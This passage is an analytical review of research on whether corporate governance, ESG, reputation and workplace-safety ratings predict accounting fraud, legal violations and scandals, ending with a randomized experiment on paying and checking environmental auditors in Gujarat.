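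A regulator could make raters agree by requiring them all to use one method. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this because it would lock in an imperfect measure, give companies a stable target to manipulate and discourage research into better measures. Correlations between raters' scores would rise close to 1, but the scores would be no more accurate than the chosen method.

Agreement can also arise without a regulator. According to *Imitate or Differentiate*, a study of social responsibility ratings, raters may agree because they all measure responsibility well or because the market rewards imitation, and they may disagree because each wants to offer something its competitors don't. A high correlation alone therefore doesn't show that raters are accurate, since they may be imitating each other or using the same evidence. The same concern applies to safety ratings of AI developers.

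ESG raters' scores may still share some real information. Berg, Jay and colleagues say the noisy scores contain a signal, especially in their relationship with share returns. If the raters' errors were independent, an average correlation of 0.54 between raters would mean that each rater's scores correlate at about 0.73 with whatever the raters are all picking up. That could be conduct, but it could also be company size, the quality of published reports or a good reputation. As the model in the previous section showed, raters who rely on reputation can agree even more closely than this and still reveal little about conduct. A link with share returns does not show that the scores reflect conduct either, because a company can reward its investors while it hides a fraud.

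## Whether ratings predict fraud and accounting failures

The four governance ratings for 2005 mostly disagreed, so they could not all be reliable warnings. Daines and colleagues followed the rated companies over the next two years to see whether any of the ratings had predicted trouble.

The raters had made strong claims for their ratings. The Corporate Library said it had marked down the boards of Enron, WorldCom and five other companies, including HealthSouth and Kmart, "well BEFORE those firms imploded". Such a list is hard to judge because it leaves out any collapses the rater missed and any companies it marked down that never got into trouble. The Corporate Library also advertised its ratings as proven to predict shareholder lawsuits. Audit Integrity claimed support from "study after study", though it warned that a company whose accounts resemble past frauds may be innocent.

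Much of the earlier evidence compared ratings with past or current performance, and raters had paid for some of it. ISS said its weights came from more than 4,000 statistical tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 4,000 tests on random data would produce about 200 significant results by chance, so a rating built this way can fit past data very well without predicting later outcomes.

### Restatements and lawsuits after 2005

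Daines and colleagues took each company's rating on 31 December 2005 and looked for two kinds of trouble, one of which was a restatement, a company's correction of accounts it has already published. In their sample, 419 companies restated revenue or expenses for at least one year between 2004 and 2007. Some of the faulty accounts were therefore already public when the raters graded the company, so this comes close to a test of hidden misconduct, although some restatements correct honest mistakes rather than fraud. The results were very similar when the researchers counted only restatements that came with a share price fall of 3% or more.

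The other kind of trouble was a shareholder class action, which 191 companies faced over the two years. The table uses the study's regression results to show how much the odds of each outcome change when a rating is one standard deviation higher. If a rating works, the numbers should be negative.

| Rating (US companies rated) | Restatement | Lawsuit | Lawsuit, after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Integrity (6,714) | −27% | −32% | −33% |
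| GovernanceMetrics (1,565) | −34% | −12%* | −27% |
| The Corporate Library (1,906) | +2%* | −18% | −14%* |
| ISS (5,059) | −3%* | +46% | +1%* |

\* Not statistically significant.

The controls in the last column are mainly company size and the behaviour of the share price. Similar controls hardly changed the restatement results.

ISS had the most prominent rating and the worst record. Its rating did not predict restatements, and companies it rated highly were more likely to face a lawsuit. The link to lawsuits disappears after the controls, probably because large companies attract lawsuits and also tend to have the formal arrangements that ISS rewarded. Investors who looked only at the rating would still have been misled. ISS did somewhat better among the 1,523 companies that all four firms rated, where higher ratings were associated with fewer restatements.

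The Corporate Library's overall grade was no better at predicting restatements, but a one-standard-deviation rise in one component, the sub-score for accounting concerns, was associated with 23% lower odds of a restatement. The firm's separate "best practices" score was also weakly associated with fewer restatements. The analysts apparently had some useful information but lost it when they combined their assessments into one letter grade.

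GovernanceMetrics ratings had the strongest link with restatements, but the link was modest. If ratings roughly follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen company that will restate has a lower GovernanceMetrics rating than a randomly chosen company that won't about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### What the best rating adds

To see whether this would help in practice, Daines and colleagues built a model that estimated each company's chance of a restatement from financial data such as debt, cash flow, spending on acquisitions and market value. The model flagged any company whose estimated chance was above 10%. They then added the GovernanceMetrics rating and ran the model again. The test covered 1,489 companies, of which 108 restated.

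| | Financial data alone | With the rating added |
|---|---|---|
| Companies flagged | 98 | 240 |
| Flagged companies that restated | 11 | 28 |
| Flagged companies that did not | 87 | 212 |
| Sensitivity | 10.2% | 25.9% |
| False positive rate | 6.3% | 15.4% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Share of flags that were right | 11.2% | 11.7% |
| Overall accuracy | 87.6% | 80.4% |

Adding the rating makes the model flag two and a half times as many of the companies that restate their accounts, but also about two and a half times as many of those that don't, so the likelihood ratio barely changes. A flagged company has an 11.7% chance of restating, compared with a base rate of 7.3%, so 88% of flagged companies do not restate.

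Absence from the list is even less informative. Of the 1,249 companies the model did not flag, 80 (6.4%) restated. An investor who bought only those companies would have reduced the risk of a restatement by less than one percentage point.

The fall in accuracy is weak evidence against the rating, since a model that flagged no companies would have scored 92.7%. The comparison is also a little unfair to the rating, because new information spreads out the estimated chances and more companies cross a fixed 10% line. The share of correct flags normally falls as a model flags more companies, but here it held steady, so the rating would probably have shown a small gain if both models had flagged the same number.

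The 17 extra restatements came with 125 extra false alarms, or about seven per restatement. An investor who can easily buy other shares may accept that many, but they would be expensive for a regulator who has to send staff to every flagged company.

The study repeated the test for lawsuits, using Audit Integrity's rating and 5,368 companies. With the rating added, the model flagged 43 of the 191 sued companies instead of 34, and false alarms rose from 209 to 237. The likelihood ratio rose from 4.4 to 4.9. The model's warning is much stronger for lawsuits than for restatements, but nearly all of that strength comes from company size and share price data, which investors can get without paying a rater.

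All these figures make the ratings look better than they are, because Daines and colleagues fitted and tested the models on the same companies. A model fitted this way picks up chance patterns in its data that will not recur elsewhere, so the researchers treat the results as an upper limit. But some of the 212 false alarms may have been correct, at companies whose faulty accounts were never discovered. If only about a third of frauds surface, as Dyck and colleagues estimate, there could be a fair number of these. Companies without flags would also include undiscovered cases, however, so the likelihood ratio would not necessarily improve.

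The detailed numbers here are from the 2008 working paper. In the 2010 journal version, Daines and colleagues are blunter about whether governance rankings give shareholders useful information: "Our results suggest that they do not." But they reject the claims of "most" of the raters, whereas the earlier abstract rejected the claims of all four. The exception is presumably Audit Integrity, which the working paper had already called a possible exception and which Kellogg Insight reports was the best predictor of company performance. It was also the rater that relied mainly on the accounts and paid least attention to the board.

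According to Kellogg Insight, the raters first complained about the study's methods. In February 2010, RiskMetrics, which owned ISS, dropped the single score and began to rate companies in four categories. A former director of a professional society for company secretaries called the study the "straw that broke the camel's back". Separate categories were a sensible change because The Corporate Library's accounting sub-score had outperformed its overall grade, although ISS's own audit sub-score had not predicted restatements either.

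### Whether admired companies keep honest books

Unlike governance ratings, *Fortune*'s survey is not designed to detect problems. It records what executives and analysts think of a company, but some evidence suggests that its results are related to the accuracy of companies' accounts. In *Does Company Reputation Matter for Financial Reporting Quality?*, Cao, Myers and Omer (2012) used reputation measures based on the magazine's America's Most Admired Companies list, with 8,081 observations from 1995 to 2009. They found that companies with higher reputation scores were less likely to misstate their accounts, even after controlling for corporate governance, audit fees and chief executive tenure.

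Companies with better reputations restated less, which fits the economic argument that a company with a valuable name has more to lose. They also paid higher audit fees. If those fees bought more thorough audits, auditors should have found more of these companies' errors, so it is harder to attribute the result to weak detection. However, a trusted company might also find it easier to persuade its auditor that an error is too small to restate.

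The University of Arkansas' *Company Reputation Associated With Higher Quality of Financial Reporting, Study Finds* describes an earlier version of the research, with 3,795 observations from 2000 to 2005, in which past misstatements did not explain a company's current reputation. If a restatement does not damage a company's reputation, fear of that damage is a poor explanation for careful accounting. Executives may fear a loss that rarely comes, or well-run companies may both earn good reputations and keep good books. In either case, a high *Fortune* ranking does not even show that a company has a clean public record.

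The results differ when the outcome is enforcement by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which usually concerns more serious cases. Tran and O'Sullivan, in *The Relationship between Corporate Social Responsibility, Financial Misstatements and SEC Enforcement Actions*, studied 20,514 company-years (each is one company observed for one year) from 1995 to 2012. The accounts for 243 of these company-years, at 96 companies, later led to SEC enforcement against the company.

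Companies on *Fortune*'s list made up 28% of those 243 company-years, but 16% of the rest. About 2.1% of admired company-years later led to enforcement, compared with 1.0% of the others. A place on the list therefore signals a higher risk of enforcement, with a likelihood ratio of 1.75, which makes it a slightly stronger signal than the flag from the GovernanceMetrics model.

Most of this is probably due to size. Large companies are more likely to be on the list and more likely to face the SEC, and after Tran and O'Sullivan adjusted for size and other differences, they found no significant link between admiration and enforcement. So the list does not show that admired companies are worse than similar companies. But people who trust a company because it is on the list usually don't adjust for size, so the unadjusted figure is the relevant one for them. The same limitation applies to Cao and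 colleagues' more favourable result, which holds only when comparing companies that are alike in the other ways the study measured.

### Success and law-breaking

Mishina and colleagues studied a much wider range of offences. strategy+business' *Doing Well by Doing Bad* describes their sample as 194 US manufacturers in the S&P 500 share index between 1990 and 1999. They searched newspapers, SEC documents and the legal newsletter *Corporate Crime Reporter*, and found almost 500 incidents, or about one per company every four years. By comparison, SEC enforcement affected only 1.2% of the company-years in Tran and O'Sullivan's sample. The State News (2009) explains that the study counted illegal activity that would benefit the company, such as tax violations, but not theft by executives for themselves.

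The main finding was that companies performing above expectations were more likely to break the law, especially if they were prominent, which meant appearing on *Fortune*'s list. This is narrower than the headline that good companies do bad things, because it concerns prominent companies in years when they are doing unusually well. A prominent company with ordinary results may be no more likely to break the law than any other company.

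Mishina told The State News that the researchers could count only the offences that had come to light. Prominent companies attract more attention, which would distort a simple comparison with obscure ones but is less of a problem for the main finding. If reporters catch, say, twice as many offences at prominent companies every year, the count there doubles in good and bad years alike, and the proportional effect of good performance stays the same. Reporters and prosecutors could create the pattern only if they scrutinised prominent companies more closely when those companies did well. That could happen, since a rich and famous defendant makes a better story and can pay a larger settlement.

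A list of offences without a comparison group is much weaker evidence. The US watchdog POGO responded to *Fortune*'s 2018 list by noting that most of the top companies had long records of fines and settlements. This shows that companies can rank highly despite plenty of known misconduct. However, most of these companies are very large, and equally large companies that are not admired might have records as bad or worse.

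An improved reputation may also cost shareholders money, even without fraud. *For the shareholders* (Lewis, 2017) reprints the abstract of a study by Yingmei Cheng and colleagues on changes in *Fortune*'s scores. When a company's score rose, its share price tended to fall and its chief executive's pay tended to rise. The researchers argue that good publicity gives a manager more power to take benefits at shareholders' expense. Higher pay is legal and public, so the result is not direct evidence about hidden misconduct, but it suggests that praise can weaken the checks on the person who receives it.

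These findings can all be true. A company can have accurate accounts and still evade taxes or fix prices, so fewer restatements can coexist with more law-breaking. Reputation could also make companies more careful on average, while a run of exceptional results tempts some to cheat to keep it going. The studies also rely on different people to discover the offences. Companies and auditors produce restatements, officials choose enforcement cases, and journalists decide what newspapers report.

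The studies disagree about whether admired companies' accounts are more reliable. Cao and colleagues found fewer misstatements at companies with high scores, while Tran and O'Sullivan found no significant benefit from being on the list. The results may differ because the studies measure failures of different severity, since most restatements never lead to SEC action. They may also differ because scores, unlike list membership, separate the most admired companies from the merely respectable ones. Researchers could try to settle the question by comparing the frauds exposed at Arthur Andersen's admired former clients with those exposed at equally large former clients with ordinary reputations.

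### Social responsibility scores and the regulator's attention

Tran and O'Sullivan mainly studied KLD's social responsibility ratings, subtracting each company's recorded concerns from its recorded strengths. Among otherwise similar companies, those with a positive total had about half the odds of SEC enforcement. The gap is much smaller when companies are compared without adjusting for their other characteristics. Positive totals occurred in 21.4% of the company-years that led to enforcement and 26.6% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 0.8. A positive total therefore lowered the estimated chance of enforcement from 1.2% to a little under 1%.

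Even the adjusted result has two possible explanations. Responsible companies may misstate their accounts less often, or the SEC may be less suspicious of them. The agency finds cases partly through tips and news reports, and it has to judge intent to bring a fraud case, so a good reputation could help a company at every stage.

To separate the two, the study estimated each company's chance of a serious misstatement from eight items, such as unpaid customer bills, inventory and profit margins. Companies with positive scores had a lower estimated chance, by about 5% of the average. But holding the estimated chance constant reduced the link between the ratings and SEC enforcement by only 7%.

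That remainder could still reflect better conduct that the eight items miss, so Tran and O'Sullivan also looked only at companies that had restated, whose misstatements are known. Those with good scores were still less likely to face enforcement, even after adjustments for the size of the misstatement and whether a commercial database had classed it as fraud. A comparison of 152 company-years that led to enforcement with 152 similar ones that did not gave the same result. Among restating companies, those with better scores were also less likely to have been under SEC investigation beforehand.

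The evidence is not conclusive. Companies with good scores may have made more innocent mistakes or cooperated more readily in ways the data do not record, and the study includes the caveat that unknown factors could explain its results. But if even part of the remaining difference is due to the SEC's trust in these companies, it is a problem for any study that uses enforcement to test a rating. The same reputation would influence both the SEC and the rater, and each company the SEC overlooked because of its good name would count as a success for the rating.

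### Recent studies of ESG ratings

Two newer studies of MSCI's ESG ratings reach more positive conclusions. In *ESG Ratings and Financial Reporting Quality*, Solomon, Palas and colleagues examined 2,807 US companies from 2012 to 2022. They measured the quality of accounts by how well this year's earnings predict next year's earnings and future cash flows. Companies with higher ESG ratings did better on both measures. The social part of the rating, which covers matters such as employee relations, was more strongly linked to the quality of accounts than the governance part was.

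Solomon and colleagues conclude that these companies report more reliably, but neither measure is a count of frauds or restatements. A water utility has more predictable earnings than a biotechnology company even if both are honest. Fraud can also make earnings look more persistent, because a manager who invents profits will usually report a steady stream of them. The second measure is better evidence because cash flows are harder to fake for long. But the study is mainly a response to a different charge, that companies use ESG ratings to distract investors from weak financial performance, and it gives little help in judging whether a highly rated company is hiding a fraud.

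The other study, which does use restatements, covered 2,386 US companies from 2016 to 2021, according to Altiorem's research summary *The hidden benefit of ESG*. The correlation between ESG scores and restatements turned negative in 2020 and 2021, at about −0.043 in each year, so the scores account for less than 0.2% of the variation in whether companies restate. If 6% of companies restate, as in Daines and colleagues' sample, a restating company would have a lower ESG score than a randomly chosen one that did not restate about 55% of the time. The figure for GovernanceMetrics ratings in 2005 was about 62%, which was still too weak to be much use.

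Chance could also explain much of this result. The study covers 9,715 company-years, an average of about 1,600 companies a year. With 1,600 companies, a correlation of −0.043 is about 1.7 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold for significance, although similar results two years in a row are some evidence against chance.

According to Altiorem, the study also claims that better ESG performance *causes* fewer restatements. This claim is based on an August 2019 statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, in which the heads of nearly 200 large US companies promised to serve workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. Average ESG scores were higher after the statement, and the negative correlation with restatements also appeared then. But much else changed between 2019 and 2021, including the start of the pandemic, and a before-and-after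 comparison cannot separate these influences. Errors in the last years studied also had the least time to surface. A stronger test would compare companies whose chief executives signed the statement to similar companies whose chief executives did not, and follow both groups for several more years.

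## Whether ratings predict environmental, labour and safety failures

Companies are fined for pollution and unsafe workplaces far more often than for accounting fraud, so researchers have more cases to test ratings against. *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2022) used a database of federal violations outside finance in which 24% of company-years had at least one violation, compared with the 1% to 3% typically found in studies of SEC enforcement. When violations are more common, an equally accurate flag also produces fewer false alarms for every correct warning.

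### What KLD's environmental ratings added

Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2008), in *How Well do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, studied 588 large US companies that KLD rated between 1991 and 2003. KLD recorded up to seven environmental strengths for each company, such as a pollution prevention programme, and up to seven concerns, such as substantial emissions. The researchers compared these with the toxic chemicals companies reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency, and with records of fines and major spills.

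They first checked whether the ratings reflected companies' past performance. KLD should have found this easy to capture, because the emissions and fines were already public. The table covers the worst 3% of companies on each of four measures (31 to 35 companies per measure) and shows what share of them KLD had given the matching concern.

| Worst 3% of companies, by | Share KLD flagged |
|---|---|
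| Emissions per dollar of sales | 53% |
| Fines per dollar of sales | 49% |
| Total emissions | 81% |
| Total fines | 68% |

KLD missed about half of the companies that polluted most for their size. This was still much better than chance, because it recorded the emissions concern in only about 13% of company-years. Anyone could have found the companies it did flag by looking up the emissions figures. KLD was better at identifying the companies with the largest total emissions, but those totals partly reflect company size.

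KLD's concerns predicted later trouble. Among companies of similar size in the same industry, those with one more concern had nearly three times the emissions. The EPA published each year's emissions about two years late, so KLD could not have copied these figures. The table shows the results for fines and spills two years after the rating.

| | Average | With one more concern | With one more concern, allowing for the company's own record |
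|---|---|---|---|
| Fines per year | 1.06 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Value of fines | $2,040 | $3,450 | $3,064 |
| Chance of a major spill | 14.0% | 16.6% | 16.1% |

KLD's strengths predicted none of these outcomes. Even companies with credit for pollution prevention did not have significantly lower emissions or fewer fines. Companies with credit for environmentally beneficial products had higher emissions and more fines than similar companies. Readers could therefore learn something about a company's future conduct from KLD's bad marks, but almost nothing from its good ones.

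The results for concerns are statistically significant, but in a sample of 3,831 company-years even a small difference can be significant. One more concern raises the odds of a major spill by about a fifth, but about five in six companies with the extra concern still report no such spill. The difference might help someone who manages hundreds of investments, but it is little help in judging any one company.

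The ratings also added little to the public record. A model that used industry, year, company size and KLD's 14 items explained 74.5% of the variation in emissions. Replacing KLD's items with the company's past emissions raised this to 83.1%, and using both gave 83.2%. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that KLD lost information by reducing detailed figures to yes or no. They also cite many studies, on subjects from college admissions to medical diagnosis, in which simple rules based on objective data almost always beat expert judgement.

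### Scores before a scandal

Utz (2019), in *Corporate scandals and the reliability of ESG assessments*, took 67 scandals at listed companies between 2004 and 2014 and looked up the companies' earlier scores from Asset4, an ESG data provider. The scores run from 0 to 100 and average about 50. Asset4 scores each company on categories such as human rights, and separately on recent controversies within each category. A lower controversy score means more bad press.

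| Type of scandal (number) | Category score, year before | Category score, scandal year | Controversy score, year before | Controversy score, scandal year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery and corruption (35) | 70.8 | 61.0 | 26.4 | 9.5 |
| Human rights (18) | 86.7 | 77.7 | 46.2 | 20.2 |
| Pollution (9) | 79.7 | 74.2 | 32.0 | 12.9 |
| Products (5) | 69.8 | 74.1 | 12.6 | 0.1 |

Companies had an average human rights score of almost 87 just before a human rights scandal. Their scores fell when the scandal became public but were back at 86 a year later and above their original level after two years. The companies' overall environmental and social scores barely changed. Utz concludes that combined scores are "useless" for predicting scandals.

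That is a stronger claim than the evidence supports, because the study has no comparison group. The companies were very large, with average market values between $62 billion and $152 billion depending on the type of scandal, and large companies tend to publish more about their conduct. Their human rights score of 87 would be uninformative if equally large companies that avoided scandal also scored 87, but a useful warning if those companies scored 95. The study does show that a company can score highly while serious misconduct remains hidden.

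The controversy scores look more promising, since all four groups already scored below average the year before. Utz therefore advises investors to look at individual indicators as well as totals. But large companies attract more bad press even in ordinary years, so without a comparison group it is hard to know how much of a warning the low scores really were.

### Funds and companies that call themselves responsible

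If ESG ratings identify well-behaved companies, funds that choose shares on ESG grounds should hold fewer companies that break the law. Raghunandan and Rajgopal compared 147 self-described ESG funds in the US with 2,428 other funds from the same managers between 2010 and 2018. They calculated how much of each fund's money was in companies that had a violation in the same year.

| Type of violation | Average share of a fund's holdings | Difference for ESG funds |
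|---|---|---|
| Any | 50.5% | +2.6 points |
| Labour | 36.9% | +3.8 points |
| Environmental | 15.1% | +1.3 points* |
| Consumer protection | 13.1% | −2.3 points |

\* Not statistically significant.

Companies held by ESG funds had slightly worse labour records than those held by other funds. Their environmental records were no better, and they paid larger environmental fines. Their consumer protection records were better. Raghunandan and Rajgopal suggest this is because consumer cases often come from the Department of Justice and get more press coverage, so fund managers are more likely to hear of them.

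The differences are small, and company size could explain some of them. A company with 500 sites will usually have more violations than one with five, even if it treats its workers equally well. The researchers adjusted for each fund's age, size and returns, and for its holdings in industries such as technology and oil, but not for the size of the companies it held. The comparison also uses holdings and violations from the same year, so it doesn't test whether ratings predict later violations.

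The study's results on the scores themselves are more damaging to ESG ratings. ESG funds did hold companies with higher KLD and Asset4 scores, but those scores rose with the amount of information companies chose to publish and were unrelated to their compliance records or actual carbon emissions, which is the pattern disclosure bias would produce.

Raters often describe their ESG scores as measures of financial risk, so they can fairly argue that most of these fines are too small to matter to investors. The median labour fine was under $20,000. The argument is weaker for ESG funds. Raghunandan and Rajgopal read the prospectuses of the 25 largest and found that 22 presented ESG issues as reasons to buy or avoid a share without mentioning financial consequences.

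Companies' own declarations are no better than ratings at predicting their conduct. In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2024) found no evidence that signatories of the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement acted in line with it, before or after signing. Signatories broke environmental and labour laws more often than their peers. These findings also make it harder to attribute any later fall in financial restatements to the declaration.

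### Evidence in the ratings' favour

Other large studies find that companies with better ratings have fewer scandals later. Altiorem's *Corporate sustainability and scandals* summarises one that covered 7,705 listed companies in more than 50 countries between 2010 and 2022. The study used scores from the asset manager Robeco, which rate from −3 to +3 how much a company helps or hinders the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, such as clean energy and an end to poverty. The researchers compared each year's score with the next year's scandals and adjusted for company size, profitability, sector and country.

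Each extra point was associated with 5.8% lower odds of a scandal, about 11% fewer scandals and about 17% fewer severe ones. Scandals occurred in 45% of company-years. If that is the chance of a scandal for a company with a score of zero, the chance would be about 49% at the bottom of the scale and 41% at the top, which is a small difference. The score is more useful for predicting severe scandals, because at 17% fewer per point, companies at the bottom would have about three times as many as companies at the top.

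The main SDG score includes past controversies, so the researchers were partly using old scandals to predict new ones. When they removed this part, the effects shrank but remained significant. The score worked best in energy and utilities, where it reflects the difference between fossil fuel companies and cleaner ones. Oil companies may well have more scandals, but investors can identify them without a rating. Robeco's *How SDG-aligned companies are better at avoiding scandals* (2024) shows that two of the three researchers work for the firm that produces the score, which gives them a stake in the result.

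Conventional ESG ratings did much worse in the same study. MSCI's scores had only weak or inconsistent links with later scandals, and in some models companies with higher scores had more scandals.

By contrast, TranSpread's *ESG and Scandal Risk* (2025), a press release about a journal article, reports that companies with higher ESG scores were less likely to have a scandal. The study covered more than 13,000 corporate events in 86 countries. It also found that share prices fell further when a scandal hit a company with a high score, possibly because investors had relied on the score.

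Ratings may be more useful alongside public records. In an undergraduate thesis at Fordham University, *Do ESG Ratings and Violation Records Complement or Substitute Each Other?*, Rosado Monge (2026) found that US companies with higher ESG ratings later had less bad news, while those with more violations had more. Companies that kept high ratings while accumulating violations were more likely to have bad news. The thesis's findings need confirmation from other researchers, but a highly rated company's violations are easy to check, and the KLD results also suggest that past records are worth checking.

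*The Retrospective and Predictive Effectiveness of ESG Ratings* compared scores from two Chinese agencies with lawsuits and other negative events at large Chinese companies between 2016 and 2020. The scores reflected past events but only partly predicted later ones. The paper also cites a 2015 study by Kang, who found that KLD's diversity and governance ratings summarised past performance and predicted future performance.

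The indicators behind a rating may predict misconduct better than the rating itself. In *Must social performance ratings be idiosyncratic?*, Svanberg, Ardeshiri and colleagues (2023) trained machine-learning models to predict social controversies from the indicators that raters collect. The models predicted them well when they had a broad set of indicators. Svanberg and colleagues argue that raters should use such models to weight the indicators instead of relying on their own judgement. Berg and colleagues found that weights cause little of the disagreement between raters, but raters could agree on weights that predict poorly. However, a model trained on controversies will also learn which companies journalists write about.

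### What a count of scandals measures

Most of the favourable studies count scandals using news reports. The SDG study used RepRisk, a company that tracks more than 150,000 sources with machine learning and over 150 analysts, according to *Signalling ESG Misconduct* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit, 2026). RepRisk sorts incidents into 28 issues and grades each one for severity and for the influence of the source that reported it. Its record is far broader than any researcher could collect by hand, but it includes only incidents that someone reports.

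The number of reported incidents depends on how often a company misbehaves, how large it is and how closely people watch it. Suppose two companies each have one incident a year for every 1,000 employees, and one incident in ten gets into the news. The chance of at least one news story in a year is about 18% for a company with 2,000 employees and 98% for one with 40,000. A study that recorded only whether each company had a scandal would nearly always count the larger one as a failure, even though its conduct is as good as the smaller one's.

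As with fraud, a rater that favours large companies will therefore seem worse than it is. A rater that marks down companies often in the news will seem better than it is, because the same companies will probably be in the news again next year, sometimes when a trial or settlement revives an old scandal.

Mirova's *Do high ESG scores actually reduce greenwashing risk?* describes a study of 417 accusations of greenwashing, or exaggerating environmental performance, against large European companies from 2015 to 2023. The largest companies and those with high ESG scores faced the most accusations. High scores may reflect exaggerated claims, but companies that publish more claims also give critics more to challenge.

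Adjusting for size, as the SDG study did, removes part of the problem but doesn't account for fame. Journalists are more likely to write about a clothing brand than about an equally large supplier of industrial valves. Looking only at severe incidents probably helps more, because the press is less likely to miss a deadly explosion than a minor fine. Share prices are not a neutral measure either. Muktadir-Al-Mukit studied 44,859 incidents and found that prices fell more when the news appeared in influential media.

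Government violation records don't rely on press coverage, but they do depend on where inspectors go. Counting violations per inspection, instead of per company, would make the comparison fairer. The dates can also mislead, because the database that Raghunandan and Rajgopal used dates each violation by the year of the penalty. In a slow consumer protection case, the misconduct may have happened well before the rating that a researcher is testing.

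### Why injury rates rank few companies

Workplace safety violations are the most common type in that database, but the size of a fine is a poor guide to how serious the violation was. Raghunandan and Rajgopal note that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, cannot impose a larger fine when a violation kills someone. Many raters and customers look at injury rates instead. The usual measure is the number of recordable injuries (broadly, those needing more than first aid) per 200,000 hours worked, or about a year's work for 100 full-time employees.

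Five hundred full-time employees work about a million hours a year. If a company that size records 10 injuries, its injury rate is 10 × 200,000 / 1,000,000, or 2.0 per 200,000 hours worked. But with the same risks, it might easily have had 7 injuries that year, or 14. If injuries occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the following 95% confidence intervals for the underlying rate.

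| Employees | Injuries in a year | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.3 to 2.3 |
| 500 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 2.0 | 1.6 to 2.4 |

The first company appears to be twice as safe as the second. But if both had the same underlying rate, chance alone would divide their 15 injuries at least this unevenly about 30% of the time. Measuring a rate of 2.0 to within 10% takes nearly 400 injuries, which means observing about 19,000 employees for one year or 500 for 38 years. A ranking of smaller companies by one year's injury rate therefore partly reflects luck. The uncertainty is often greater than these figures suggest, because one accident can injure several people and some injuries go unreported.

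Deaths are much harder to use. Suppose a normal site has one death a year for every 30,000 workers, and a dangerous site has ten times that rate. With 500 workers, the normal site has a 95% chance of going three years without a death, and the dangerous one has a 61% chance. Three years without a death therefore lowers the odds that a site is dangerous by only about a third.

A low injury rate is also weak evidence about the risk of explosions and other rare disasters, which often have different causes. Better footwear and tidier floors reduce falls but don't prevent a corroded pipe from failing. The best-known example is BP, which had a low injury rate before its Texas City refinery exploded in 2005.

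Chatterji and colleagues had one measure closer to this kind of danger, which combined refusals of hazardous waste permits with orders to stop offshore drilling or production because of unsafe conditions. KLD's overall environmental scores did not predict it, but such events occurred in only about 2% of company-years, so the study could easily have missed a modest relationship.

OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs recognise individual sites for good safety management. OSHA sends a team to review each site and normally requires an injury rate below the industry average over three years. If the industry average is 3.0 injuries per 100 workers a year, a site with 100 workers and average risk would meet the injury requirement about 46% of the time. A site with half the average risk would meet it 96% of the time, and one with 50% more than the average risk 8% of the time. The requirement is a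 reasonable filter for common injuries if sites report them honestly, but sites have a reason to leave some injuries unrecorded because they need a low count to keep their status.

Recognised sites are also exempt from OSHA's routine inspections, so having few recorded violations is weak evidence that they are safer. Deaths would provide a fairer comparison, because OSHA investigates them at recognised sites too. Researchers would need to compare deaths per hour worked at recognised sites and at similar sites outside the programme, and combine many sites over many years to have enough cases.

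## Experiments on how raters are paid and chosen

Most of the studies so far compare highly rated companies with others, so they can't show why a rating misses misconduct. The rater may lack information, work carelessly or want to keep a client, and each of these could produce much the same list of missed scandals. To separate these causes, researchers have to change how raters are hired, paid or checked and keep everything else the same. Economists did this with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

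### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who should visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution and report the results to the regulator. An audit firm can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and it can lose its certification for a false report. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants said they paid about 24,000 (roughly $480), so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

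Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half of the plants in a new system for two years, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
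- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, which made it possible to compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

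Under the old system, the auditors' reports greatly understated pollution. The legal limit for particles in chimney smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of that limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Only 7% of the auditors' readings were over the limit, compared with 59% in the back-checks. Auditors seem to have made up readings that were low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention.

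The table covers all the pollutants, using approximate shares calculated from the study's regression results.

| Readings over the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| According to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |

Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, they caught at most 35% of violations under the old system and at most 86% under the new one. The share of readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit fell by about 80%.

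Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when they audited plants in the new system. Auditors who had been willing to file false reports became much more truthful when their pay no longer depended on the plant and someone might check their work, so the improvement didn't come from more honest firms joining the new system.

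Plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings are genuine because the plants had long records of violations.

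The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters, and many of them stayed over the limit. They had the most to fear from an accurate report. When the regulator acted on a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Accurate audits improved conduct where a bad result had consequences, and a rating that nobody acts on may not improve it.

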